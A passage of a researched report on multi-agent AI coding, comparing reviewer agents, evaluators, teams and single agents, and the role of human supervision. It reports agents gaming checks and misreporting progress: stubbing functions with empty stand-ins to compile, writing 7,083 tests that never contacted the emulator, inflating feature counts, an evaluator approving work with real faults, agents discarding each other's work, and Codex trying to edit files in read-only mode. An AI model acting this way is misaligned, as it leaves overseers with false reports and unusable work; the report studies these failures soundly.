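Two of the problems show how a critic can help or hurt. In a library for drawing charts, clearing a chart also erased settings that hid some of its labels. Working alone, Claude Code wrote 45 lines to restore the settings afterwards, and they failed the hidden tests. The critic noticed that the reviewer had overlooked the real cause, and the coder then changed the function that erased the settings. That fix took about 20 lines and passed. In an astronomy library, the task was to add one option. The reviewer asked what would happen if someone called a related function separately, the critic didn't object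 that this was outside the task, and the coder made extra changes that broke the program. The rule about citing code might not prevent this, because a reviewer can cite real code to support an unnecessary request.

### An evaluator that uses the program

Anthropic has described a harness in which a planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a specification and a generator writes the code. An evaluator with the authority to pass or fail the work then clicks through the finished application in a browser and checks its database. Before each stage, the generator proposes what it will build and how to test it, and it revises the proposal with the evaluator until they agree. They agreed on 27 criteria for one stage, the level editor of a game-making program.

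At first, the evaluator found real problems but rated them as minor and approved the work. It also tested only the obvious features. The engineer who built the harness read the evaluator's logs for judgements that seemed wrong and revised the prompt. It took several rounds of this to get reasonable grades. Even so, the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make the generator critical of its own work.

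A single agent's version of the game maker looked right, but the characters in its games didn't respond to the controls. The three-agent version produced a playable game with a few faults, at more than 20 times the cost. The harness's designer judged only one run of each. The planner had also expanded the request to 16 features, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the evaluator.

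With a newer model, Opus 4.6, the engineer moved the evaluator to the end of the run. The evaluator was no longer worth its cost on tasks the generator could do reliably alone, but it still helped with harder ones. In a music program that took about four hours and $124 to build, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The repair-and-break formula predicts this pattern, because a more accurate generator leaves the evaluator less to repair, while each evaluation costs about as much as before.

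### False alarms at Cloudflare and Ericsson

False alarms become more of a problem as code improves. Suppose 10% of changes are faulty, and a reviewer flags 80% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 changes, it will flag 80 faulty ones and 90 sound ones, so more than half of its alarms are false. Developers who see enough false alarms will stop reading the reviewer's alarms.

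Cloudflare's *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the internet infrastructure company first tried existing review tools, but they weren't flexible enough for an organisation of its size. It then gave a model the diff and a simple prompt. The model returned vague suggestions, flagged syntax errors that didn't exist and recommended error handling for functions that already had it.

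Cloudflare's current system uses up to seven specialised reviewers for areas such as security, performance and documentation. Each has a list of things it must not report, such as dangers that depend on unlikely conditions, and Cloudflare found these lists the most valuable part of the prompts. A coordinator running on a stronger model removes duplicates and speculation, and reads the source code to check uncertain findings. Any critical finding blocks the merge, but a single warning doesn't. An engineer can override the system with the comment "break glass".

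In the 30 days to 9 April 2026, the system carried out 131,246 reviews of 48,095 merge requests, GitLab's equivalent of pull requests. Reviews produced about 1.2 findings each, took a median of under four minutes and cost an average of $1.19. Engineers often push further changes after a review, which leads to another review, so the average cost per merge request was about $3.25. The total for the month was about $156,000. Cloudflare saves money by using only two agents on the smallest changes, which costs an average of 20 cents, compared with $1.68 for a full review.

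Cloudflare calls the system's accuracy impressive but publishes no rate of correct findings. It is proud that engineers used the override on only 0.6% of merge requests, but that is weak evidence of accuracy, since most findings don't block anything and engineers can ignore them. Cloudflare also writes that the security reviewer has the highest share of critical findings, at 4%, but in its own table the code-quality reviewer's share is 8.6%.

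Ericsson, the telecoms company, asked developers to rate the findings of four review agents, each covering one aspect of quality. The developers rated 96% of 206 findings correct and considered 69% of the correct ones important enough to fix, so about two-thirds of all findings were both correct and worth acting on. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) summarises this study, which is by Laiq and colleagues. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, has reported that 75% of the comments from its own system were correct. Neither company's figures measure how many faults the reviewers missed.

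Other systems have done much worse. *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026) cites a study of 3,109 pull requests that found a lot of noise in agents' feedback. *When Single Agent Is Enough* (2026) ran CodeAgent, a well-known team of reviewer agents, from its creators' replication package, but dropped it from the planned tests because most of its comments had nothing to do with the code. The filtering around a model may therefore matter as much as the number of reviewers, though none of these studies tests that directly.

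### What makes a review expensive

In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, a draft by Codex cost 19 cents and Claude's review added 25, so the review cost more than the work it checked. Checking a solution to a short, hard problem without running the program takes nearly as much work as solving the problem. Lin writes that review costs much less than the work it checks, which is plausible when a worker has spent an hour searching a codebase and produced a 50-line change.

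The maintainability of the code also affects how many tokens the agents use. Gullstrand Heander and colleagues had four agents review 465 agent-written pull requests and a fifth make the fixes, and repeated this with three models. They used CodeHealth to score the maintainability of the changed files from 1 to 10. With each extra point, the agents used between 3.5% and 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. A typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, would need roughly 22% to 35% fewer tokens than a typical unhealthy one, with a score of 2.8.

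The reviewers took more steps on the unhealthy code but didn't write more comments. The difference in steps disappeared when the researchers adjusted for file size, so the extra steps were probably due to longer files. One of the researchers works at CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, but the team published its main hypothesis and analysis plan before it finished collecting data.

### Reviews that only seem to have happened

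A review that finds no problems looks the same as one that failed silently. Xu and Chen found three such failures in OpenTerminalAgent, Xu's program for running coding agents from different companies together.

In the first, the program sent the reviewer only part of the material but counted the reply as a finished review. When Xu and Chen recreated the fault, the old version accepted a favourable verdict even when the reviewer had received only 1% of the text. In the second, the program recorded a review as complete even if someone had cancelled it while its process was shutting down. In the third, the program accepted a well-formed verdict even though the reviewer's process had ended with an error after printing it.

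Xu and Chen discovered the third fault while collecting data for a larger study. The program hadn't recorded how each process ended, so they couldn't tell which reviews were affected. They set aside 25 completed observations and started again. Under their remedy, the harness counts a review only if the reviewer received everything, returned a usable verdict and finished without an error, and it records all three.

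They also explicitly asked the reviewer to change the code, to test whether it could. Claude had no tools for writing files. Codex tried to edit files in all five trials, but the harness kept it in read-only mode, which blocked every attempt.

In an earlier pilot, Claude and Codex commented on each other's answers to 20 questions about a codebase but couldn't change them. Eight answers drew at least one important criticism, though with so few answers the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Codex found important problems in six of Claude's ten answers, and Claude found them in two of Codex's ten. These counts don't show that Codex is the better reviewer, because the two sets of questions differed and a Claude model judged which criticisms were important. Still, a model may give useful comments even if it does damage when it has to rewrite code.

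### Reviews that never end

Yan reports that Devin and Devin Review often go through several review cycles and find new bugs each time, which can take a while. The new bugs may be real, but a reviewer that has to look for faults will usually find something to mention, and every fix gives it new code to criticise.

The simplest remedy is to limit the number of rounds. Qiu and Gill allow five exchanges between reviewer and critic. Ding, Zimmermann and Ahmed (2026), in *Agents with Feelings?*, allow three revisions and then return the latest version. But the latest version isn't always the best. Anthropic's engineer, who used an evaluator to improve web designs over 5 to 15 rounds, often preferred a version from the middle. For code, a harness could keep the version that passes the most tests.

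Making agents more careful doesn't reliably improve their code. Ding and colleagues used prompts to give teams of a planner, a coder and a reviewer different personalities and emotions. Fearful and highly conscientious teams revised more, often unnecessarily, and used more tokens, but didn't consistently write better code. The models were small and old by late 2026, so newer ones may respond differently.

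Cloudflare prevents repeated arguments by showing the coordinator its previous findings and the replies to them. If an engineer answers "won't fix", the system treats the issue as settled. If the engineer disagrees and gives reasons, the coordinator either accepts them or argues back. The coordinator therefore no longer has a clean context after the first round. Anthropic's evaluator can end the loop by approving the work once it meets all the agreed criteria. But if both agents forgot a requirement when they wrote the criteria, the evaluator can approve work that doesn't meet it.

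### Whether reviewers catch architectural errors

There is little evidence that reviewer agents catch architectural errors. Cloudflare lists catching them among its own system's weaknesses. Its reviewers see the diff and the surrounding code, but not why the system is designed as it is or whether a change takes it in the right direction. If a change alters how other programs must call a service, a reviewer can point this out but can't check that all those programs have been updated.

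Gullstrand Heander and colleagues provide some indirect evidence. After their fifth agent had applied all the review comments, the median CodeHealth score was unchanged. Either the reviewers didn't ask for structural improvements or the agent didn't manage to make them. CodeHealth mostly measures problems inside files, such as overlong functions, so it would miss many architectural errors.

Two cases from individual projects suggest that a reviewer agent's ability to catch a fault depends on where the fault is. Radha's reviewer agent could spot a line missing from a module because the omission was visible in that module. In Raph's project, none of the eight pull requests contained the code that should have delivered the agent's first instruction, so each could look complete to the automated reviewer.

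Reviewers that read the whole codebase at intervals should have a better chance of finding such gaps. Cursor used some reviewers that saw only the codebase, and Carlini had an agent criticise his compiler's design, but neither reported how many architectural errors those agents found. Researchers could run a controlled test fairly easily by planting known faults in working programs, such as a third copy of a discount rule, and giving some reviewers the diff and others the whole codebase. They would also need to include sound programs, because a reviewer that always recommends a redesign would flag every faulty program.

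## One agent, a pair or a large team

Every reviewer or extra worker uses tokens that a single agent could have used on the same job. To judge whether a team is worth having, you need to know how well one agent would do with the same number of tokens. Few comparisons report this, and teams look less impressive in those that do.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose an agent has a 60% chance of repairing a fault, and a reliable test shows whether a repair works. If three agents try independently, at least one will succeed about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³). One agent making three fresh attempts would do equally well for the same money, so the gain comes from the extra attempts rather than from teamwork.

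In a fair comparison, both sides use the same model and reasoning setting and have the same tasks, grader and budget. Time is reported separately, because time and money usually can't both be equal. For example, ten agents working for one hour cost roughly as much as one agent working for ten hours.

Comparing a single agent with a team takes more than one run of each. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) cites a study in which token use on a single coding task varied up to thirtyfold between runs. Using more tokens also doesn't guarantee a better result. In *BeyondSWE* (2026), a benchmark of coding jobs, many of the runs that used the most tokens seem to have used them on repeated exploration and failed repairs. Experimenters therefore have to test whether a team's lead comes from using more tokens, rather than assume it.

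In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe a team with four roles, built on their open-source platform of the same name. A researcher studies the problem and writes a specification, an engineer writes the code, and a reviewer has to approve the pull request. A manager decides who works next and passes all the messages between them. The team solved 72.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified.

| Problems solved | System | Model | Reasoning setting |
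|---|---|---|---|
| 72.2% | Agyn's team | GPT-5 and GPT-5-Codex | Medium |
| 71.8% | OpenHands | GPT-5 | High |
| 71.8% | mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5.2 | High |
| 65.0% | mini-SWE-agent | GPT-5 | Medium |

In a later blog post, *Coding Agent Teams Outperform Solo Agents*, Benkovich writes that the team's 7.2-point lead over mini-SWE-agent, in the last row, "comes purely from the team structure". But mini-SWE-agent is deliberately bare, with a command line as its only tool. OpenHands gives its agent more tools and came within 0.4 points of the team, or two problems out of 500. That comparison is uneven too, because OpenHands used high reasoning, according to the post.

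The team had other advantages over the bare agent. Its engineer and reviewer ran on GPT-5-Codex, a model specialised for code. When technical failures interrupted a run, Benkovich and Valkov let the team resume from its saved work. They give no costs, and they didn't try removing any of the roles. Their paper is more careful than the blog post, and in it they warn against reading much into small differences on the benchmark.

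### Equal time and equal money

*When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026), a University of Illinois study, provides a much better comparison. The researchers had Codex build whole programs, either alone or with permission to run up to 20 subagents at once. They drew 30 tasks at random from each of two benchmarks with hidden tests. In NL2Repo, the agent gets only a written specification of a Python library. In ProgramBench, it also gets a finished copy of the program it has to rebuild, which it can run on any input.

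The main agent decided how to divide the work. It always chose to delegate, usually to between seven and ten subagents. The scores below are the average share of hidden tests passed.

| Benchmark and model | One agent | With subagents | Cost of one agent | Cost with subagents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NL2Repo, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.7% | 70.6% | $3.02 | $11.56 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.2% | 77.4% | $5.69 | $18.32 |
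| ProgramBench, GPT-6 Sol | 69.5% | 71.0% | $1.77 | $5.52 |
| ProgramBench, GPT-6.1 Sol | 79.5% | 84.2% | $5.50 | $14.30 |

Subagents raised the score every time, but by less than five points and at roughly three to four times the cost. More than half of the largest gain came from one program, where the single agent scored 13.0% and the team 87.7%. The small gains are also hard to distinguish from chance. Two runs of the same arrangement on a ProgramBench task differed by about seven points on average, and on 10 of the 30 tasks, repeating the comparison changed which arrangement scored higher.

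Partway through the NL2Repo runs, the team was ahead of the single agent at equal time but behind it at equal spending. After five minutes, the team had passed 47.2% of the tests and the single agent 16.9%. When each had spent $3, the team had passed 31.5% and the single agent 67.1%.

The team probably had an early lead on NL2Repo because the benchmark tests modules separately, so a finished module can pass while others are still missing. ProgramBench tests the whole program, and nothing passes until an agent has written the file that connects the modules. The team wrote that file later than the single agent, after a median of 11.6 minutes instead of 9.0, and never had an early lead on ProgramBench.

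The subagents also saved little time overall. They cut the average NL2Repo run from 27 minutes to 19, but saved no time on ProgramBench with the same model. Geng and Neubig's team of agents had been slower than a single agent.

Lyu and colleagues also tried subagents running on GPT-5.6 Luna, which costs about a twentieth as much per token as Sol. These teams cost more than a single Sol agent and scored about two points lower on both benchmarks. A low price per token doesn't help much if the main agent has to make up for the subagents' weak work. Cursor succeeded with cheap workers, but its worker model was level with much more expensive ones on benchmarks.

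### What one agent can do instead

The subagents helped more on ProgramBench's hard tasks. To find out why, Lyu and colleagues read 17 single-agent runs. In every one, the agent stopped right after one of its own checks passed, even though many hidden tests would still fail. In one run, the agent was rebuilding a database tool, but its tests never connected to a database.

The researchers then added an instruction to the single agent's prompt. Before stopping, the agent had to try all the commands and options of the finished program, record the results, and compare its own program's results with them.

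| Model | One agent on hard tasks | Average gain from subagents | Average gain from the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56.4% | 8.8 points | 6.7 points |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.5% | 6.0 points | 0.8 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 73.5% | 2.8 points | −1.5 points |

With GPT-5.6 Sol, the instruction produced about three-quarters of the subagents' average gain and raised the cost by 50%, while subagents raised it by 275%. A few large improvements account for much of the instruction's average gain. It raised the score on one task from 47% to 75%, but its median gain was only 1.3 points, compared with 4.9 for subagents. The instruction also requires a finished program to copy, which most projects don't have.

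With the newest model, the single agent already worked longer before stopping, and subagents added less. Reviewers also become less useful as the coder improves.

A single agent can also have the fresh contexts that make subagents attractive if its conversation is cleared periodically. Lyu and colleagues tested this in much longer runs on three hard tasks. They took code that one agent had worked on for 8 to 12 hours, then either let the agent continue its conversation or cleared it every three hours. The fresh sessions made faster progress in the first hour on every task. On a tool that displays differences between files, the agent that kept its conversation spent an hour checking syntax highlighting because that was the only open item in its notes, and six hours later it still passed the same tests. The fresh sessions read the manual, tried many options and gained 10 to 20 tests within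 half an hour.

A new team starting from the same code improved it sooner than the fresh sessions did, but didn't end up clearly ahead for the same money. This supports Lin's suspicion that swarms benefit more from small contexts than from parallel work. If so, restarting one agent is a much cheaper way to get that benefit.

The long runs also provide evidence about architectural errors. With GPT-5.6 Sol, one agent wrote all 7,728 lines of the file-comparison tool in a single file, while the team split its version into 22 files. Across the three tasks, the average function had a complexity of 25.6 in the single agent's code and 16.0 in the team's, compared with 4.5 in the original programs. The team scored clearly higher on the file-comparison tool at equal cost, but the single agent did better on a compiler, whose parts depend heavily on each other.

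This is weak evidence that teams design better software. The team's prompt included instructions to split the program into modules and never let two subagents write the same file, but the single agent had no such instructions. With GPT-6.1 Sol, the single agent split its code into 21 files anyway, close to the team's 26.

A single agent can also play every role in turn. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that this produces the same results as a team whose members run on one model and see the same history, because the model receives the same text either way.

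Using one agent should also be cheaper. If each of four steps adds 1,000 tokens, four separate agents process 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens, or 10,000 in total. One agent that keeps its earlier computation processes only the 4,000 new tokens. In tests with GPT-4o mini on two sets of short programming problems, one agent playing every role solved 92.1% and 81.4% of the problems, compared with 91.6% and 81.1% for separate agents. The savings are partly theoretical because the researchers estimated the cost by assuming ideal reuse of earlier computation.

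The argument works against teams whose agents differ only in their job titles. It doesn't apply to a reviewer with a clean context or a worker that sees only its own task, because these agents don't share the same history. One agent playing each role in turn also can't match the speed of several working at once.

### Tasks that divide and tasks that don't

The value of a team depends heavily on the kind of task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four kinds of team, matching their total reasoning tokens. In the first and simplest team, agents worked separately and the system joined their answers at the end. In the second, an orchestrator assigned the work and checked the results. In the third, equal agents debated, and the fourth combined an orchestrator with discussion. The researchers, from Google and MIT, tested 260 combinations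 of model, design and benchmark.

| Task | One agent | Separate agents | Agents with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | about 55% | 63.1% |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | 56.8% | 17.0% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 52.2% | 44.4% | 50.6% |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line jobs) | 34.4% | 35.0% | 27.8% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can study company filings while another reads the news. Crafting is harder to divide. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the object. When an orchestrator split the same task among three agents, it assigned the recipe to one and the inventory, which every agent could already see, to another. Only the third agent's work was necessary.

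When the token budget is fixed, wasted turns leave fewer tokens for useful work. A single agent took about 7 turns per task, and the team that combined an orchestrator with discussion took 44. Each attempt averaged 4,800 tokens in total, which leaves about 670 tokens per turn for the single agent and 110 for the team.

All four kinds of team did slightly worse than one agent on SWE-bench Verified, but this is weak evidence about coding. Kim and colleagues used only 20 problems for each model and design, so individual scores could easily be off by 20 points. Their budget was tiny for a coding job, and the newest models they used are about a year old. A typical SWE-bench repair also changes a few lines in one place, so a team has little work to divide. None of their six benchmarks involves building a large program.

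One estimate is that adding agents stops helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. Lyu and colleagues' agent teams still gained above that level, but in ordinary runs they had to spend several times as much.

Kim and colleagues also report that separate agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These numbers estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, not the increase in failed tasks. By the paper's estimate, the share of failed tasks was only 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent.

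Even within coding, whether a team beats a single agent depends on the task. In *Do More Agents Help?*, Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested six team designs on ten benchmarks with GPT-4.1, and only one beat a single agent overall. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, all six did. On HumanEval, a similar set, four did, and a team that debated its answers solved 94.7% of the problems, compared with 85.0% for the single agent. The researchers gave the agents the same step limits but not the same number of tokens, and the debating team used 1.39 times as many as the single agent across all ten benchmarks. Short, self-contained problems like these suit repeated attempts, so it's hard to tell how much the debate itself helped.

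Teams can also lose a correct answer that one member already has. Fu and colleagues compared the first agent's answer with the team's final answer on 371 maths problems in one of the other designs. The team corrected 6 wrong answers but changed 36 correct answers to wrong ones.

Anthropic tested this more directly by having groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent also had facts that the others lacked. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, but groups on other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. A coding team has the same problem when only one worker has learned that the bank expects prices in pence.

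### Forty-five agents looking for security flaws

Most of these problems matter less in a search for security flaws, where agents don't depend on each other's work. Anthropic gave 45 agents running on Mythos Preview a shared forum and asked them to find flaws in 15 open-source projects. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate arbiter agent decided which flaws were real and new. The swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, while agents working independently, each on an assigned section of code, found 21 using 6.5 million.

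The swarm found about 9.9 flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about 3.2. But Anthropic had confined the independent agents to core directories, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were outside them. Anthropic considers the two methods about equally efficient inside those directories. Much of the swarm's lead may therefore come from its freedom to search wherever flaws were easiest to find, and Anthropic could have given agents working alone the same freedom.

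The two methods found only 12 flaws in common, so the swarm missed 9 of the 21 that the independent agents found. Together they found 275. The swarm had some advantages because its agents built tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw. The experiment compares agents that coordinate with agents that don't, so it doesn't show what one agent would have found with 27 million tokens.

The model also mattered. A swarm of the same design running on Opus 4.8 found 41 flaws.

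### A pair or a large team

None of these experiments compares a coder and reviewer pair with a large team on the same project. Lyu and colleagues didn't test a pair, Cursor's database experiment compared two swarms, and the Claude and Codex experiment compared pairs only with lone coders. A direct test on the 30 ProgramBench tasks would cost only about $3,300 if a pair and a larger team each ran every task three times, with a budget of $18.32 per run.

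For now, the preference for pairs rests on practitioners' testimony. Yan recommends them from experience at Cognition, which sells such a pair. Matthew Hou, a reader who commented on Benkovich's post, writes that his biggest gains came from using one pass to write code and a completely separate pass to check it. He suspects that Agyn's review loop contributed more than its specialised roles, and asks for a test that keeps the loop and removes the roles. He gives no measurements, but this is the right test. Agyn's team is close to a pair, with one engineer, one reviewer and two agents that support them.

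The main argument for a pair is that one agent makes all the decisions about the code, which is also the reason for the single-writer rule. CooperBench shows what can go wrong when more than one agent makes them. But a pair works no faster than its coder, and on a long job the coder's context fills up unless the harness restarts the coder.

Large teams offer speed, breadth and small contexts. Small contexts are the weakest reason to use a large team, because a single agent can restart with a fresh context. Speed is a better reason when the work splits into separate parts with their own tests, as when Carlini's agents were fixing hundreds of independent test failures. Breadth matters most in searches, such as the one for security flaws.

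Larger teams can use more tokens per agent even when the work divides well. In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. A smaller team may still use fewer tokens in total. For example, two agents using 300,000 tokens each use fewer than eight using 100,000 each. Token use per agent also doesn't measure whether the software works.

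A detailed specification can make a large team practical even when the parts depend on each other. SQLite's manual already specified most of the behaviour when Cursor's agents started, although the planners still had to make the shared design decisions. Without a detailed specification, a large team works best on pieces that never have to fit together. For example, ten agents could each design a different home page for the shop, and the owner could choose one.

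A large team has the most trouble with a program whose parts depend on each other and whose owner is still deciding what it should do. Suppose the shop wants to add subscriptions but hasn't decided whether customers can pause them. That choice affects billing, deliveries and refunds, and the owner may change it after seeing a first version. A pair would have only one coder's work to revise, while a swarm might already have built several incompatible versions.

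## What human supervision adds

The owner of the shop has to decide whether subscribers can pause, because no agent can look up a decision that nobody has made. People who work with teams of agents also state the intent, approve the design, watch the run, read the changes and accept the result. The phrase "human supervision" covers all five jobs, but they catch different faults and take very different amounts of time.

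### What each act can catch

Stating the intent means telling the agents what the software is for and what it must do. If a shop's owner says that subscribers can pause their subscriptions, the agents are unlikely to leave that feature out. A gap in these instructions affects everything built on them. For example, Cursor's first instructions for its browser led to a design that could not accommodate JavaScript.

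A person reads the plan and approves the design before the agents write most of the code. The shop's developer might notice that billing, deliveries and refunds would each keep a separate record of which customers have paused. At this stage, the developer can fix that architectural error by changing one paragraph of the plan. But the agents can still depart from a good plan when they write the code.

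A supervisor who follows the agents' messages and logs while they work can see faults in how the team operates, such as agents overwriting each other's changes or weakening a test to make it pass. These faults are much harder to reconstruct afterwards.

A person who reads the code changes may spot problems that no test covers, such as an insecure shortcut or a refund calculated in the wrong unit. A missing feature is harder to notice this way because the changes contain no code for it.

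To accept the result, a person tries the finished program and decides whether to release it. A tester who pauses a subscription and still gets charged has found a fault without reading any code. But the tester learns almost nothing about the program's structure and will probably miss rare faults.

### The port of Bun

When agents moved Bun from Zig to Rust in May 2026, its creator, Jarred Sumner, kept all five acts in some form. Sumner explains in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) that Bun kept having memory faults, such as using memory after freeing it, which Rust's compiler mostly rejects. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, so he was also demonstrating his employer's product.

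The agents ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days, using about $165,000 worth of tokens. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year to port it by hand. His estimate may be optimistic, because according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, a rewrite estimated at nine months can take over two years when developers keep adding features to the old version that the new one then needs too.

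The goal was unusually easy to state because the new Bun had to behave like the old one. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run against either version. They made more than a million checks on each of three operating systems.

Before the agents wrote any code, Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust. Claude turned the discussion into a porting guide. Agents also wrote a list of how long each piece of data should stay in memory. Reviewer agents checked both documents, and Sumner read them before trying the process on three of the 1,448 files.

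At the peak, 64 agents worked in four copies of the repository. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two reviewers looked for faults, and another agent applied the corrections. The reviewers had a clean context, and Sumner told them to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer found code that compiled without an error but freed a pipe's memory while an outside library was still using it.

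Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. About two minutes into the first full attempt, they began running git commands that set aside or discarded each other's unsaved work, so he had those commands banned. Later, when he asked for code that compiled, some agents replaced the troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He changed the agents' instructions instead of repairing the code by hand, so each correction applied to all later work.

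Sumner read much of the new code alongside the original Zig, but he mainly checked whether the reviewers were catching the differences. When all the tests passed, he made sure they were really running, tried some commands himself and merged the code.

The port introduced 19 known regressions, or faults in things that used to work. In one, an agent lowered a storage limit from 2,048 to 64 and noted in a comment that the number was a temporary stand-in. This cut the number of file names Bun could hold from 8.4 million to about 270,000, too few for some real projects. Anyone who read that line would have had a good chance of catching the mistake, but the tests evidently never used enough files to expose it. In another, an agent put a necessary step inside a check that Rust leaves out of release builds, so the program worked for its developers but failed for users.

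Sumner says the team has fixed all 19, and that the new version also fixes 128 bugs from the old one. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June, as Willison (2026) confirmed on his own copy in July. At that point, Bun's other users could get it only as a preview.

### A change to 189 files that nobody read

Sumner had the old program and its tests as an oracle. *Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) describes a change with no oracle for the new behaviour and no human review of the code. Joël Abenhaïm is the sole developer of the program he changed, a 717,725-line coding agent that his company distributes.

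In that program, closing the panel where an AI was answering also cancelled the request. Abenhaïm wanted the request to continue, so that a user who reopened the panel would see the answer still arriving, with nothing lost or repeated. Much of the surrounding code assumed that the panel stayed open. The existing unit tests could show whether the change broke existing behaviour, but none covered the new behaviour.

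Abenhaïm used one agent in successive sessions, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, rather than a swarm. He gave the agent a detailed request, and it wrote a specification that covered 110 files. In 14 further sessions, it compared the specification with the source code, made about 85 corrections and expanded the scope to 160 files. The total is approximate because five sessions have incomplete records, and Abenhaïm counts each of them as five corrections. The agent found nothing to correct in the last session, and he froze the specification.

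The agent then wrote the code in under two and a half hours. Another session fixed compiler and test errors, and 17 more compared the code with the frozen specification and made 116 corrections. Abenhaïm stopped when two sessions in a row found nothing to correct, and only then ran the program. It worked, and he saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions of use. The change took three days and cost $2,430.

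During the project, Abenhaïm only wrote the request, confirmed its scope, skimmed the specification, started the sessions and tried the result. But his agent works under a system prompt of about 250,000 characters, with hundreds of rules that he added after earlier failures. He had therefore done much of the supervision before the project began.

Checking code this way makes sense, because each session had a fresh context but could still see the specification. However, the stopping rule can easily leave faults undetected. If a session has a 20% chance of noticing a particular fault, two independent sessions will both miss it 64% of the time, and sessions that run on the same model probably miss some of the same faults. The number of corrections also did not fall steadily, going from four in the fourteenth session to ten in the fifteenth and zero in the sixteenth.

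Thirty sessions without a bug also don't rule out rare bugs. A bug that appears in one session out of twenty has a 21% chance of not appearing in thirty (0.95³⁰). Timing bugs, which were a main danger in this change, are often rarer than that.

One success shows that a large change can work without human code review, but not how often. It also can't show whether five checking sessions would have done as well as 17, or what a human reader would have found. Abenhaïm acknowledges that he had no comparison and was reporting on his own product. He has published the session logs and the program, so outsiders can test the panel, but the source code is closed. After the release, he changed his mind about one detail of the interface. Checking the code against the specification would probably not have prompted this, since the code presumably matched the specification.

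### Work that only looked finished

Agents can pass every automatic check and still have done almost nothing useful, and a person may discover this only by looking at the result. In March 2026, one developer used up to 20 Claude agents at a time to build robotocore, an emulator of Amazon's cloud services (AWS) that runs on a programmer's own computer and builds on the open-source project Moto. robotocore's *A digital twin of AWS, built in 96 hours* describes a night when the developer told an agent to extend the tests to all 147 services, adding "You're in charge".

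The agents produced 7,083 tests overnight. Later that day, a routine review found that 96% of them never contacted the emulator. Amazon's client library rejects badly formed requests before sending them, and the tests counted this rejection as a pass, so they would have passed with the emulator switched off. The project deleted 6,811 of the tests and added an automatic check that allows at most 5% of tests to skip the emulator.

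The project's account doesn't identify who noticed the problem. A person or an agent could have found it quickly by switching off the emulator and running all the tests, without reading any of them. That same morning, reviews by 20 agents had led to fixes for 80 bugs in the emulator, but the reviewers were apparently looking at the services and not at what the tests proved.

Microsoft has published a similar story about a word processor. After 534 sessions, the agents' system reported 1,111 finished features. The writer found that many were obscure properties of the file format, each counted as a feature, or new tests for code that already worked. The program still had no ruler for setting margins, though the ruler had been on the list for 22 consecutive sessions. There was always more file-format work available, and it always passed review and raised the count. Someone reading each change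 would have seen only sound code, but could have found out what was missing by opening the word processor.

### Which acts the projects kept

Some teams have a policy that people don't read the code. *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026) sets out the rules for a team at StrongDM, which sells access-control software. The rules forbid people to write or review code, and agents work from specifications and scenarios instead. Willison (2026), who had seen a demonstration, connects the method in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* with what others call a "Dark Factory", where no person looks at the code.

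| Project | Intent | Design | Run | Changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bun port | Keep the old behaviour | Sumner read both guides | Watched for most of 11 days | Read in part | Checked the tests, tried commands |
| 189-file change | One detailed request | Skimmed | Started each session | Unread | Used in about 30 sessions |
| robotocore | Match an existing emulator | Not reported | Prompted by day, left alone overnight | Not reported | Not reported |
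| Carlini's compiler | A goal and many tests | Set in part | Watched for mistakes, added tests | Not reported | Built Linux and other programs |
| StrongDM's rules | Specifications and scenarios | Not reported | No interaction | Forbidden | Agents test against scenarios |

People stated the intent in all five projects, but as far as the accounts show, nobody read every change. The jobs were too different for the table to show which human actions made a project succeed. Sumner supervised more closely than most and got good results, but he also had the best oracle.

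### The case for ending routine review

In *The End of Code Review* (2026), Martin Monperrus of the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm argues that agents should replace people as the routine readers of code. He presents no new data. He lists four purposes of code review: finding faults, enforcing conventions, spreading knowledge and keeping the team aware of changes to the code. He thinks agents can now serve all four at lower cost. Developers at large organisations spend 10% to 15% of their working hours on review, and earlier research at Microsoft found that human reviewers mostly comment on style and small improvements and rarely catch deep faults.

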